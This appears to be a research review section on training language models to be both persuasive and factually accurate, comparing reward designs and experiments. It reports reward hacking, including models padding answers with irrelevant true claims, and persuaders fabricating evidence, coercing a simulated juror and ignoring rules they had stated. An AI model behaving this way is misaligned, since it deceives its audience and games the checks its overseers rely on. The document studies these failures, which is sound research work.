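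The binary reward also gives full marks for "I don't know". On short questions, training with this reward reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6%, and the model declined to answer more often. On long answers, Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the share of incorrect claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% under a VeriScore reward. The model made nearly as many correct claims as before. Its score on a general test of answer quality fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for the model trained with VeriScore.

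The binary reward itself gives no credit for those correct claims. The researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour, and stopped training if any general ability dropped by more than 10%. A model also trained to persuade would have a further reason to change its behaviour, so the same safeguards might not be enough.

### True but irrelevant claims

If a reward increases with detail, a model can raise its score by adding true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

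The researchers then trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different parts of their reward. They tested each on six sets of questions and had GPT-4o compare the answers with the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
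| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version rewarded for precision and detail had the highest precision and made many more supported claims than the untrained model, but its answers did worst with the judge. The researchers found that general statements with little connection to the question had inflated its scores. Adding the relevance term fixed much of the problem but lowered precision by a few points. The problem came back when they raised the weight on detail tenfold. They chose precision and relevance for their main model, which made 23% more supported claims than the untrained model. No people checked the results, and the final evaluation also used VeriScore, though with different models inside it.

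Amatya and colleagues looked more closely at these filler claims, which the evidence supports but which don't address the question. In a first run, they retrained a model with the same reward but without its relevance term, then tested it with a question about a garden designer named Diego Suarez. The answer included a disclaimer that the model had no information about him, followed by a general explanation that garden designers consider the climate and soil. It scored 0.93 for factual precision and 0 for relevance. Among the methods that produced long answers, about two fifths of responses contained filler. The reward increased with the number of filler claims, even in a second run that included the relevance term.

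These findings show that the reward favours filler, but not that training produced it. The model made about 1.4 filler claims per biography before training and 1.1 after. On a set of more general questions, the number rose only from 4.0 to 4.4. The training was short, and the model might have exploited the weakness further in a longer run. Human reviewers agreed with the relevance checker on only 55% of the claims it marked irrelevant, so the true amount of filler is probably lower.

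### How much accuracy improves

Amatya and colleagues ran their reproducibility study mainly to find out whether published methods for improving factuality work. They rebuilt five of these methods: three that use reinforcement learning and two that learn from answers ranked or labelled in advance. They first copied each original set-up as closely as they could, then applied all five to the same 8-billion-parameter model and compared them on two sets of long questions and two of short ones.

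None of the published results reproduced in full. With two exceptions, no method clearly beat the untrained model in the common comparison. The first exception, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies only because its answers had shrunk from an average of 274 words to 3. The researchers attribute this mainly to the short example answers it had learned from. The second, the reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, raised the F₁ score on biographies by 0.017 once the researchers had removed irrelevant claims.

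This is weak evidence against that reward, though. The rebuilt version trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original length, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The researchers also trained each method only once. They also found more generally that changing the source of evidence affected the scores more than changing the training method did.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, also found little gain in precision from the VeriScore-based and binary rewards. On Llama-3.1-8B, precision went from 62.9% to 63.0% with the VeriScore-based reward and to 62.6% with the binary one, while recall rose from 67.7% to about 81%. The models learned to make more supported claims, but about the same share of their claims was wrong.

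Luo and colleagues' own method trains a model to judge its knowledge before it answers:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. VeriScore checks each step of the reasoning, and the researchers label the step reliable or unreliable.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever depends on unreliable steps.
4. The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer itself.

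On a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised precision from 62.7% to 72.5%, while recall fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. Answers became 61% shorter. A short answer is therefore not always a sign of gaming, because a model can also shorten its answers by leaving out claims it is likely to get wrong. Recall fell so little partly because the formula ignores supported claims beyond the target *K*. The training labels and the final scores both came from VeriScore, so some of the gain may be specific to that checker.

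### When the answer must also persuade

Adding a persuasion reward changes which shortcuts earn a high reward. Answering "I don't know" may protect accuracy, but it gives a listener no reason to change position. A single true sentence about Fenbridge would probably be less persuasive than the whole message, and facts about its medieval market would add little to the case for a lower speed limit. The persuasion reward might therefore partly replace a relevance judge, though a long list of loosely related facts could still persuade a simulated listener. This argument is based on how the rewards work, not on an experiment.

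The shortcut with the highest reward would remove the false claim without weakening the message. The persuader could replace the sentence about every other town with one about a single town where injuries fell, leaving out a town where they didn't, or with another sentence about worried parents, which the checker would drop. Either replacement would bring precision to 100% and might keep the full 8 points of persuasion. A coverage reward could discourage the selective example if its checklist included the town where the policy failed, but mentioning that town might lower the persuasion score.

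## Combining the two rewards: weighted sums, constraints and adjustable models

GRPO needs one score for each draft, but a model trained to be both persuasive and accurate gets two. A developer can add the two rewards, set a minimum level of accuracy, or count persuasion only when a draft passes an accuracy check. A developer can also build a model whose balance between the two goals can be changed after training. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from work on safety, summarization, mathematics and code, because experiments on persuasion have mainly used the simplest method.

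### Weighted sums

A weighted-sum reward has the form

$$r = r_{\text{persuasion}} + \lambda \, r_{\text{factuality}}$$

where λ is an exchange rate. With persuasion in points and accuracy in percentage points, λ = 0.1 means that the developer would give up one point of persuasion for ten percentage points of accuracy.

Of three new invented persuaders, A moves listeners by 12 points with 70% accuracy, B by 10 points with 80%, and C by 9 points with 92%. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier if no other possible persuader dominates any of them. The table shows their total scores at different weights.

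| λ | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 13.6 | A |
| 0.10 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 18.2 | A |
| 0.15 | 22.5 | 22.0 | 22.8 | C |
| 0.20 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 27.4 | C |
| 0.30 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 36.6 | C |

No value of λ makes B the best choice, because B beats A only when λ is above 0.2 and beats C only when λ is below about 0.083. The best choice switches from A to C as λ rises past 0.136.

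No weight selects B because it lies in a dent in the frontier. On a graph of persuasion against accuracy, the straight line from A to C passes through 10.6 points at 80% accuracy, and B is below it. If B moved listeners by 11 points, the frontier would bulge outwards there, and any λ between 0.10 and 0.17 would select B. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, call the results that a weighted sum can reach "supported" points. Trying more weights won't find unsupported points such as B.

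The Tchebycheff rule can select B. It measures how far each persuader falls short of the best available value on each goal, and judges the persuader by the larger shortfall instead of adding the two scores. A is 22 percentage points short on accuracy, B is 2 points short on persuasion and 12 percentage points short on accuracy, and C is 3 points short on persuasion. If a percentage point of accuracy counts for 0.15 points of persuasion, the larger shortfalls are 3.3 for A, 2.0 for B and 3.0 for C, so B wins with the smallest. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) proved that, for a smoothed version of this rule and under mild conditions, each choice of weights has exactly one best result, and a small change in the weights moves this result only a little. Their proof covers problems small enough to write out as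 a table of states, and language generation is too large for that. The rule also applies to a persuader's average results, so it doesn't translate directly into a score for a single draft.

### A minimum level of accuracy

Constrained training replaces the exchange rate with a floor. If *P*(θ) is the average persuasion of a model with weights θ, *F*(θ) is its average accuracy and *F*₀ is the floor, the problem is

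$$\max_\theta \; P(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\theta) \ge F_0$$

A floor of 80% rules out A, and B is more persuasive than C, so the answer is B. A floor is also easier to explain than a weight. A health agency can require at least 95% of its claims to be true without knowing how many points of persuasion a false claim is worth.

Reinforcement learning can't enforce a floor directly, because it only makes high-scoring answers more common. The usual solution is to turn the floor into a penalty whose size changes during training. This gives the Lagrangian:

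$$L(\theta, \lambda) = P(\theta) + \lambda \, (F(\theta) - F_0), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Training alternates between adjusting the model to raise *L* and adjusting λ. λ rises while accuracy is below the floor, which increases the penalty for falsehood, and falls once accuracy is above it, which gives persuasion more relative weight.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this method to language models. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximized helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. Rewritten for accuracy, their update is

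$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \, \lambda_k \, (F_0 - F(\theta_k))$$

where α sets the speed. They estimated average harm with a moving average, so that one unusual batch of answers would not change λ much. They report that the method handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better than fixed weights did.

The Lagrangian has a weakness that isn't obvious from the statement of the problem. At any moment λ is a fixed number and λ*F*₀ is the same for every draft, so the model is training on a weighted sum. The next table shows the update applied to the three persuaders, with a floor of 80% and α = 0.1, assuming that training jumps at each step to the best persuader for the current λ.

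| Step | λ | Best persuader | Accuracy minus floor (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | A | −10 |
| 2 | 0.111 | A | −10 |
| 3 | 0.123 | A | −10 |
| 4 | 0.140 | C | +12 |
| 5 | 0.118 | A | −10 |
| 6 | 0.133 | A | −10 |
| 7 | 0.152 | C | +12 |

B is the correct choice of the three, but training alternates between A and C. Real training changes a model gradually, so it would not jump like this and could even stay near B for a while, but no value of λ would give B the highest combined reward.

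Persuasion researchers don't seem to have used an adjustable λ to enforce a minimum accuracy. Wei and colleagues define their goal as persuasion subject to a minimum level of alignment, but they train with a fixed penalty for each misaligned strategy, so their reward is a weighted sum.

### Average accuracy or accuracy in every message

A developer could also meet the floor by sending 55% of listeners to A and 45% to C. The average accuracy would be 80%, the same as B's, and the average effect would be 10.6 points, compared with B's 10. A single model could achieve the same result by learning to write like A in 55% of conversations and like C in the rest.

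Mixing fills the dent on average, so B is no longer on the frontier. But more than half of the listeners now get messages in which 30% of the claims are false, and they don't benefit from the more accurate messages C sends to other people. If the accuracy floor applies to every message, the mixture doesn't meet it and B is the best choice. Whether the frontier has a dent therefore depends on whether the developer applies the floor to each message or to the average. A frontier drawn from averages can look smooth because it includes mixtures that would be unacceptable as a policy for individual conversations.

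Dai and colleagues originally wanted a limit on every response, but settled for a limit on the average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee anything about all possible responses. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can meet an average limit and still give unsafe responses. In their example, a model answers two prompts with harm scores of −10 and 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although half of its answers are unsafe. They call this safety compensation.

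They also produced it in training, starting from a model whose average harm was already below the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer, because it already met the limit. Their own method counts only violations, replacing the harm score *C* with max(*C*, 0), so that a very safe answer can't make up for an unsafe one. With this change, the number of unsafe responses fell.

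The same change works for accuracy. Suppose a message's score drops by λ for each percentage point its accuracy falls below a floor of 80%, with no bonus for exceeding the floor, and that each persuader's messages all have the same accuracy. A then scores 12 − 10λ, while B scores 10 and C scores 9 whatever λ is, so B scores highest whenever λ is above 0.2. The method still adds two numbers, but it no longer rewards accuracy above the floor, so C loses the advantage that kept B from scoring highest.

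Applying a floor to each message is also problematic because messages contain few claims. The speed-limit message contains four, so it can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and a floor of 80% allows no errors. With one false claim, it scores 75% and fails. If the persuader adds a fifth claim that is true but irrelevant, such as that Fenbridge has a market, the message scores 80% and passes with the false claim still in it. Limiting the number of false claims would remove this loophole but would be stricter for long messages.

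Several successors to Safe RLHF change how the limit works:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. Its own method requires the model to meet the limit with high confidence. The difference matters when the sample is small. If a checker rates 80 of 100 independent claims as true, the persuader's real accuracy could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%.
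- *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps the average limit but uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Part of the motivation is cost, since Safe RLHF has to train three models.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights alone and applies the trade-off while the model is writing.

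All of these methods aim to reduce harmful answers, which a model can nearly always avoid by refusing, so their results may not carry over to accuracy in persuasion.

### Gating

A gate counts persuasion only if the message passes the factuality check:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{persuasion}} & \text{if } r_{\text{factuality}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold *t* of 80%, A scores 0, B scores 10 and C scores 9, so B wins again. A gate also prevents a message from making up for the penalty by being more persuasive. Under a flat penalty of 8 points, a message that moves listeners by 14 points with a made-up statistic still scores 6, more than an honest draft that moves them by 5. A gate gives the message with the made-up statistic 0, however persuasive it is.

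The best evidence for gating comes from mathematics. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve competition problems in no more than 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. The length reward was much easier to earn. In one small model, it reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Changing the weights did little to help. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

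They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With their own training algorithm, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Each reduction in the weight on length now also allowed more overlong answers, as intended.

Liu, Dong and colleagues placed the gate on the easier goal, but it isn't obvious which goal is easier for a persuader. If inventing evidence is the quickest way to persuade, a gate on persuasion would keep the model from earning the persuasion reward that way. But a message made only of sentences like the one about worried parents would pass the gate and earn the full persuasion reward, so the gate would need a second condition, such as a minimum number of relevant claims.

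A gate also provides less feedback during training. Messages with 10% and 79% accuracy both score zero, so a persuader gets no credit for improving from one to the other. If every draft in a group fails, the group provides no training signal for GRPO. This could easily happen if a developer added a gate to a persuader that already fabricated evidence in nearly every conversation. Starting with a low threshold and raising it would help.

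The gate should give failed messages a score below anything that an honest message is likely to get. An honest message can backfire and move listeners by −2 points. If failed messages score 0, that honest message scores lower than a false one that fails the gate.

Persuasion researchers don't appear to have tested a strict gate on factual accuracy. The closest work is *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, in which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a sales agent with a main reward that other checks could scale up or down within limits.

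### Rewards on different scales

The exchange rate a developer chooses may not be the one used in training. Suppose a simulated listener gives belief change in points, while a checker gives accuracy as a share between 0 and 1. If the developer simply adds them, a perfectly accurate message gains 1 over a completely false one, the same as it would gain from one extra point of persuasion. Adding them this way sets λ to 0.01 in the units used above.

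Liu, Dong and colleagues deal with this by normalizing each reward before adding them. Their method, called GDPO, applies GRPO's advantage formula to each reward separately:

$$A_i = \frac{p_i - \text{mean}(p)}{\text{std}(p)} + \lambda \, \frac{f_i - \text{mean}(f)}{\text{std}(f)}$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> and *f*<sub>i</sub> are the persuasion and factuality rewards of draft *i*. A further normalization across the whole batch keeps the numbers in a stable range. The table compares the two methods on four invented drafts, leaving out this last step and setting λ to 1.

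| Draft | Belief change | Claim accuracy | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | −1.19 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 5 | 100% | −0.35 | +0.51 |
| 3 | 6 | 75% | −0.03 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 10 | 50% | +1.57 | +0.06 |

When GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them, the accuracy score has almost no effect, and training strongly reinforces the draft in which half the claims are false. When it normalizes each reward first, the fully accurate draft 2 gets the highest advantage. Draft 4 still gets a slightly positive advantage, so equal weights may not be enough to discourage it.

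Separate normalization also makes the penalty that λ sets for falsehood vary from prompt to prompt. In this group, equal weights make one percentage point of accuracy worth 0.12 points of persuasion. In a group whose drafts all scored between 98% and 100% for accuracy, the same weights would make a one-point difference count for far more, even if it came from a mistake by the checker.

*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, warns that the reward with the most variance can dominate the total whatever weights the developer chooses. A simulated listener's score could easily be that reward. If its score for the same message varies by three points from one run to the next, this noise will often outweigh a real difference in accuracy. Normalization doesn't solve this, since it shrinks the listener's signal along with the noise. Averaging several reactions to each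 message would help, but each reaction requires another run of the listener.

### Which goal did the draft miss?

Adding the rewards also discards information. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1. In a group of four drafts, two persuade but contain a false claim, one is accurate but unpersuasive, and one fails on both counts. The first three each total 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage, +0.58. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that this happens whenever totals are equal. This is partly the purpose of a weighted sum, because λ is supposed to define which drafts are equally good. Normalizing each reward separately, however, gives the accurate draft +0.73 and the two false ones +0.42 each, because accuracy was rarer in this group. A persuader that seldom produces an accurate draft would then learn more from each accurate draft.

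GRPO can also fail to distinguish a large success from a small one. In a group of two drafts where one fails both goals, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one goal or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Liu, Dong and colleagues show that their method preserves this difference.

A third problem arises when the two rewards conflict, as persuasion and accuracy often do. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that opposed rewards partly cancel, which leaves the totals close together. GRPO then divides by a very small standard deviation and turns minor differences into large advantages. For example, at λ = 0.136, persuaders A and C tie at about 21.5 and B scores 20.9. In a group with one draft from each, B's draft would get an advantage of −1.41, and it would get the same advantage if it scored only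 0.01 below the other two.

In tests on calling software tools, a small model trained with GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and gave 80.7% of its answers in the correct format, compared with 76.3%. These figures are averages over five runs, so the gains, though modest, are probably not due to chance.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, propose a different correction. In their example with three rewards, one reward is on such a large scale that its variance makes up 91% of the quantity GRPO normalizes by, although that reward is only weakly related to the other two. They replace this quantity with one based on the correlations between rewards, which don't depend on scale. After training with their method, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of a set of programming problems, compared with 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO, although fewer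 of its programs ran without errors.

The two corrections would affect a persuader differently. Hu and colleagues change only the divisor and still add the raw rewards, so a persuasion reward measured in points would still outweigh an accuracy reward between 0 and 1. The developer would have to put both on sensible scales before adding them.

### Models with an adjustable balance

With the methods described so far, each new balance requires another training run, so mapping the whole frontier would require many. Researchers have tried to avoid this by combining separately trained models and by training one model to follow a stated balance.

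Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, took the first approach. They started from one pretrained model, trained one copy on each reward, and averaged the copies' weights:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

λ can be anything from 0 to 1, and changing it requires no further training. Averaging produces a single new model, whereas the mixture of A and C gives some listeners one persuader and some the other. For the method to work, the averaged model must do at least as well on each reward as the average of the two originals' scores. An equal blend of A and C therefore needs at least 10.5 points of persuasion and 81% accuracy. A blend that reached those scores would dominate B, and no listener would have to get messages with only 70% accuracy.

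One of their tests is fairly close to combining persuasion and accuracy. They trained models to summarize news articles and online posts, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. The averaged models came close to those trained directly on weighted sums. Their measured distance from an ideal result was 0.367 on news, compared with 0.340 for direct training, and 1.176 on posts, compared with 1.186.

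Averaging works only if the two copies stay fairly similar. *LEMUR* (2026) tried it on a simulated running robot and got no usable compromise, even though both copies had started from the same weights. This may be because training began from scratch rather than from a pretrained model. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that a merged model can do badly on every goal if the specialists differ too much. Specialists in persuasion and accuracy might well differ that much, since the persuasion specialist could learn to write long, confident arguments and the accuracy specialist to say very little.

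Newer versions are designed to improve the blend. Bone Soups trains each specialist on a mixture of the rewards weighted toward one of them, so each gets some training on every goal. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) adapts the blend to the prompt as well as to the user's preferences. That could be useful for persuasion, because some positions have much more true evidence behind them than others.

Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization, or MODPO, appeared in 2024. It still trains one model for each balance, but it learns from pairs of answers and so avoids the cost of reinforcement learning. For each pair it calculates

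$$z = \frac{1}{w}\left(\beta d - (1-w)\,m\right)$$

and trains the model to make *z* larger. Here *d* measures how much training has increased the model's preference for the better answer on the first goal, *m* is that answer's lead on the second goal, *w* is the weight on the first goal, and β limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Applied to persuasion, each pair would have a more persuasive draft and a less persuasive one. If the more persuasive draft was also more accurate, the model would get a stronger push towards it, and if it was less accurate, a weaker one.

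Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, used MODPO to study when two goals require a trade-off. Before training, they measured how often the two goals favoured different answers in a pair. When people rated the answers, helpfulness and correctness favoured different ones in only 2.7% of pairs, and every trained model improved on both. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77% of pairs, and the models had to trade one for the other. A developer could run the same check for persuasion before training, by counting how often the more persuasive of two drafts is also the less accurate.

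The check failed on a second set of data, which GPT-4 had rated. Helpfulness and truthfulness ratings conflicted in only 19% of pairs, and the starting model's scores on the two were closely correlated, yet every trained model became less truthful according to the scoring model. Much of the apparent conflict was related to style. The trained models wrote very long and repetitive answers, and when Tsoi and Dönmez blocked the repetition, scores on both goals rose by 0.10 to 0.15. A measured trade-off may therefore come partly from how style affects the scoring model. Tsoi and Dönmez also found that neither merging neighbouring models nor picking the nearest one consistently matched training a model for the desired balance, though they trained each model only once.

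The second approach states the desired balance between rewards in the prompt. Rewards-in-Context, another method from 2024, labels training answers with their reward values and teaches the model to write answers that match the values requested. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, uses reinforcement learning with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and scores each answer with the weights in its prompt. Training shifts towards the balances that the model currently handles worst. MAESTRO took about 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for Rewards-in-Context and 102 for eleven separate training runs, and on most tasks it had the best trade-off frontier of the methods compared.

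Lee and colleagues also rescored the answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO kept its lead, but the scores of Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the particular reward models used in training more than the goals those models were meant to measure. A persuader trained with one checker should therefore also be scored with a different one.

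Their summarization task rewarded both the quality of a summary and its faithfulness to the source, but the two reward models' scores were almost unrelated, so there was hardly any trade-off. Neither that test nor the one by Rame and colleagues shows how an adjustable model would perform when a false claim directly increases its other reward. Nobody seems to have trained such a model for persuasion and factual accuracy. It would greatly reduce the computation needed to map the frontier, but anyone who could edit its prompt could also set the weight on accuracy to zero.

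## Experiments that trained for both goals

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on joint training. In a simulated courtroom, they trained persuaders with and without a penalty for dishonest and coercive methods. Two studies of sales agents also aimed for both persuasion and factual accuracy, and one tested its agent on real customers.

### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

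The courtroom games use trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, which Cheng and colleagues had split into separate items of evidence. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 trials for training and 100 for testing. The persuader plays the prosecutor and sees the full list of evidence, while the juror sees only the charge and what the prosecutor writes. Invented claims are much easier to detect here than in a political argument, because the checker can compare each argument with a fixed list instead of searching the web.

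The persuaders were two open models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B below). A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror. Each game had three turns, in which the persuader wrote about 500 words and the juror replied and stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The main experiments used a stubborn juror that started at 10% and was prompted to require overwhelming, corroborated evidence. The persuasion reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability, so it couldn't exceed 0.90.

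After each game, the model that plays the juror also works as an auditor. It looks for 42 persuasion strategies, of which Wei and colleagues class 11 as misaligned:

- Four distort the facts: false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, rumours and false promises.
- Seven put improper pressure on the juror: dictating its belief, misstating the rules of the decision, impersonating an authority, threats, discouragement, social punishment and creating dependency.

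To check for false information, the auditor lists every invented person, object, document, date or number, which also gives a count of fabrications per game. It doesn't count vaguer statements that go beyond the evidence.

### What persuasion alone taught

When belief change was the only goal, 100 training steps raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B persuader and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B one, so the juror ended at about 96% on average. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose much less, by more than 25%, but this measure counts each strategy only once per game, however often the persuader uses it.

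One of the test trials concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first argument, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and noted that nobody had seen the theft or confessed to it. In the next turn, the trained 4B persuader presented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a public house. Neither was on the list of evidence, and the trial took place before 1914, when surveillance video did not exist.

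Wei and colleagues ran a separate prompting experiment to see which strategies were associated with large changes in belief. The two models argued 8,800 games under various prompts, most of which allowed only one strategy. After correcting for differences between trials, models and prompts, they found some of the strongest correlations for misrepresentation, dictating the juror's belief and false information. Logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point) were also associated with larger shifts. These correlations don't prove that any one strategy caused the change, but they suggest that honest methods could also earn reward.

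The persuader may also have been unable to tell that some of its claims were invented. Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabrications from each of three stages of training, then asked the models from each stage whether the claims were true. Claims invented late in training were easier to recognize as false, perhaps because they were cruder. But on the same claims, models from later in training made more mistakes. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked the question on its own. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is deception, where the model can tell a claim is unsupported but makes it anyway, and some is hallucination, where it can't tell.

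### Why instructions and clean examples wore off

Wei and colleagues first tried to prevent misalignment without changing the reward. They gave the persuader a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. In two further versions, they also fine-tuned the persuader on 614 games in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. These games came either from the same model or from GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model. The table shows how much each method reduced misaligned strategies per game before any reinforcement learning, apparently compared with the basic prompt.

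| Preparation | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean games | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Instructions and clean games from GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1% | −16.4% |

The improvement faded when the researchers then trained these persuaders for belief change alone. The versions that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat less misaligned than the others at the same stage, but they also moved back towards misaligned strategies. This is expected from the training method, because instructions and examples change a model's initial drafts, but GRPO still reinforces the drafts that change the juror's belief most, even when they break the prompt's rules.

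The reasoning the persuaders wrote before each argument shows that the instructions could have little effect. In the trial of Samuel Harvey for assault, a 4B persuader listed the forbidden strategies and wrote that it would make no false claims. It then presented a letter, supposedly written two days before the assault, that appeared nowhere in the evidence. It also falsely claimed that someone had checked the letter against estate records.

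### Adding a penalty

The next experiment changed the reward itself. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, it was

$$r = (\mu_3 - \mu_0) - 0.3\,m$$

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's initial and final beliefs and *m* is the number of different misaligned strategies that the auditor found. All the persuaders had the instructions in their prompt, and training lasted 200 steps. Wei and colleagues report these results:

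| Starting point | Model | Fall in misaligned strategies | Gain in belief shift | Approximate final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 4B | 56.7% | 27.3% | 0.62 |
| Instructions | 8B | 55.3% | 26.0% | 0.47 |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | 4B | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.64 |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | 8B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 0.55 |

The persuaders that had first learned from their own clean games ended up about where the persuaders with instructions alone did.

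The values in the last column were calculated for this report by applying each gain to the original models' shifts of 0.49 and 0.37, because Wei and colleagues don't state the baseline for their percentages. The persuasion baseline must be a model from before reinforcement learning, because a 26% gain on the 0.86 that persuasion-only training reached would be 1.08, which is off the scale. However, the baseline could be each persuader's own starting point, which instructions or clean games may have changed.

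The 56% fall in misaligned strategies is probably also measured from the starting model, but the baseline could be the persuasion-only run. The conclusion would hold even then. If persuasion-only training raised the number of misaligned strategies by 25%, a 56% fall from that level would leave it 45% below where it started.

The penalized persuaders improved on both goals, so the starting models must have been inside the Pareto frontier. This is not surprising, because nobody had trained them to convince this juror and they could still learn better ways to present the evidence.

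The penalized persuaders moved the juror much less than the persuasion-only ones, even with twice as many training steps. One reason is that, under the penalty, a misaligned strategy raises the reward only if it adds more than 0.3 to the juror's belief, so training pushes the persuader to give up those that add less. A lower penalty would probably have produced more persuasion and more misalignment. Wei and colleagues report only one value, so their results don't show how the trade-off changes with the penalty weight.

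Incomplete training may also explain part of the gap. Wei and colleagues attribute the modest gains of persuaders given only instructions to limited exploration of honest strategies. Clean games from a stronger model give GRPO more good arguments to reinforce. Persuaders that learned from GPT-5.4-mini achieved a better balance under the same penalty, which suggests that the others had not reached the frontier when training stopped. The best of these small persuaders did about as well on both measures as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did without such training.

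In the case of the stolen bag, a penalized 4B persuader that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini argued from items on the list. The juror's belief rose to 35% after the first argument and 82% after the second. Yet the second argument added no new evidence and only repeated the discovery under a bed, the locked room and the false denials, with more emphasis on how they fitted together. A rational juror might give some weight to a better explanation, but an increase of 47 points seems far too large.

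The order of evidence can also affect simulated jurors more than it should. In prompting experiments, Cheng and colleagues found more convictions when the strongest evidence came first than when the same evidence came in reverse order. A penalized persuader may therefore learn, in part, to exploit a simulated juror without saying anything false. The resulting gains in persuasion might be smaller with people.

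### Why distortion fell less than coercion

Most of the fall in misaligned strategies came from a drop in coercion. Wei and colleagues found distortion harder to reduce and don't say why, though their set-up suggests several explanations.

A persuader can easily drop a coercive sentence such as "the probability of guilt is now 98%" and keep the rest of its argument. But if it has forged a confession, the rest may depend on that confession, so removing it can weaken the argument much more. Hallucination could also be a factor, since a persuader that can't tell invented details from real ones will find it harder to learn which to leave out.

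The penalty still leaves a strong incentive to fabricate evidence when the real evidence is weak. The calculation below compares an honest argument with one that contains a forged confession, in two hypothetical cases.

| Case | Honest belief shift | Shift with forgery | Honest reward | Reward with forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Weak evidence | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

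If a juror starts at 10% and an honest argument gains 0.60 or more, forgery can add at most 0.30, so it never increases the net reward. When the evidence is weak, forgery can increase the net reward substantially. An average over all the test trials could hide this difference.

The fabrication penalty is also a flat 0.3, whether the persuader invents one document or six. Once a draft contains one fabrication, adding more doesn't increase the penalty, so the persuasion reward favours adding them if they help. Cutting six fabrications to one doesn't reduce the penalty either, so training doesn't reward partial progress. The same rule applies to coercion, but removing every trace of a phrase may be easier than checking every detail in three long arguments.

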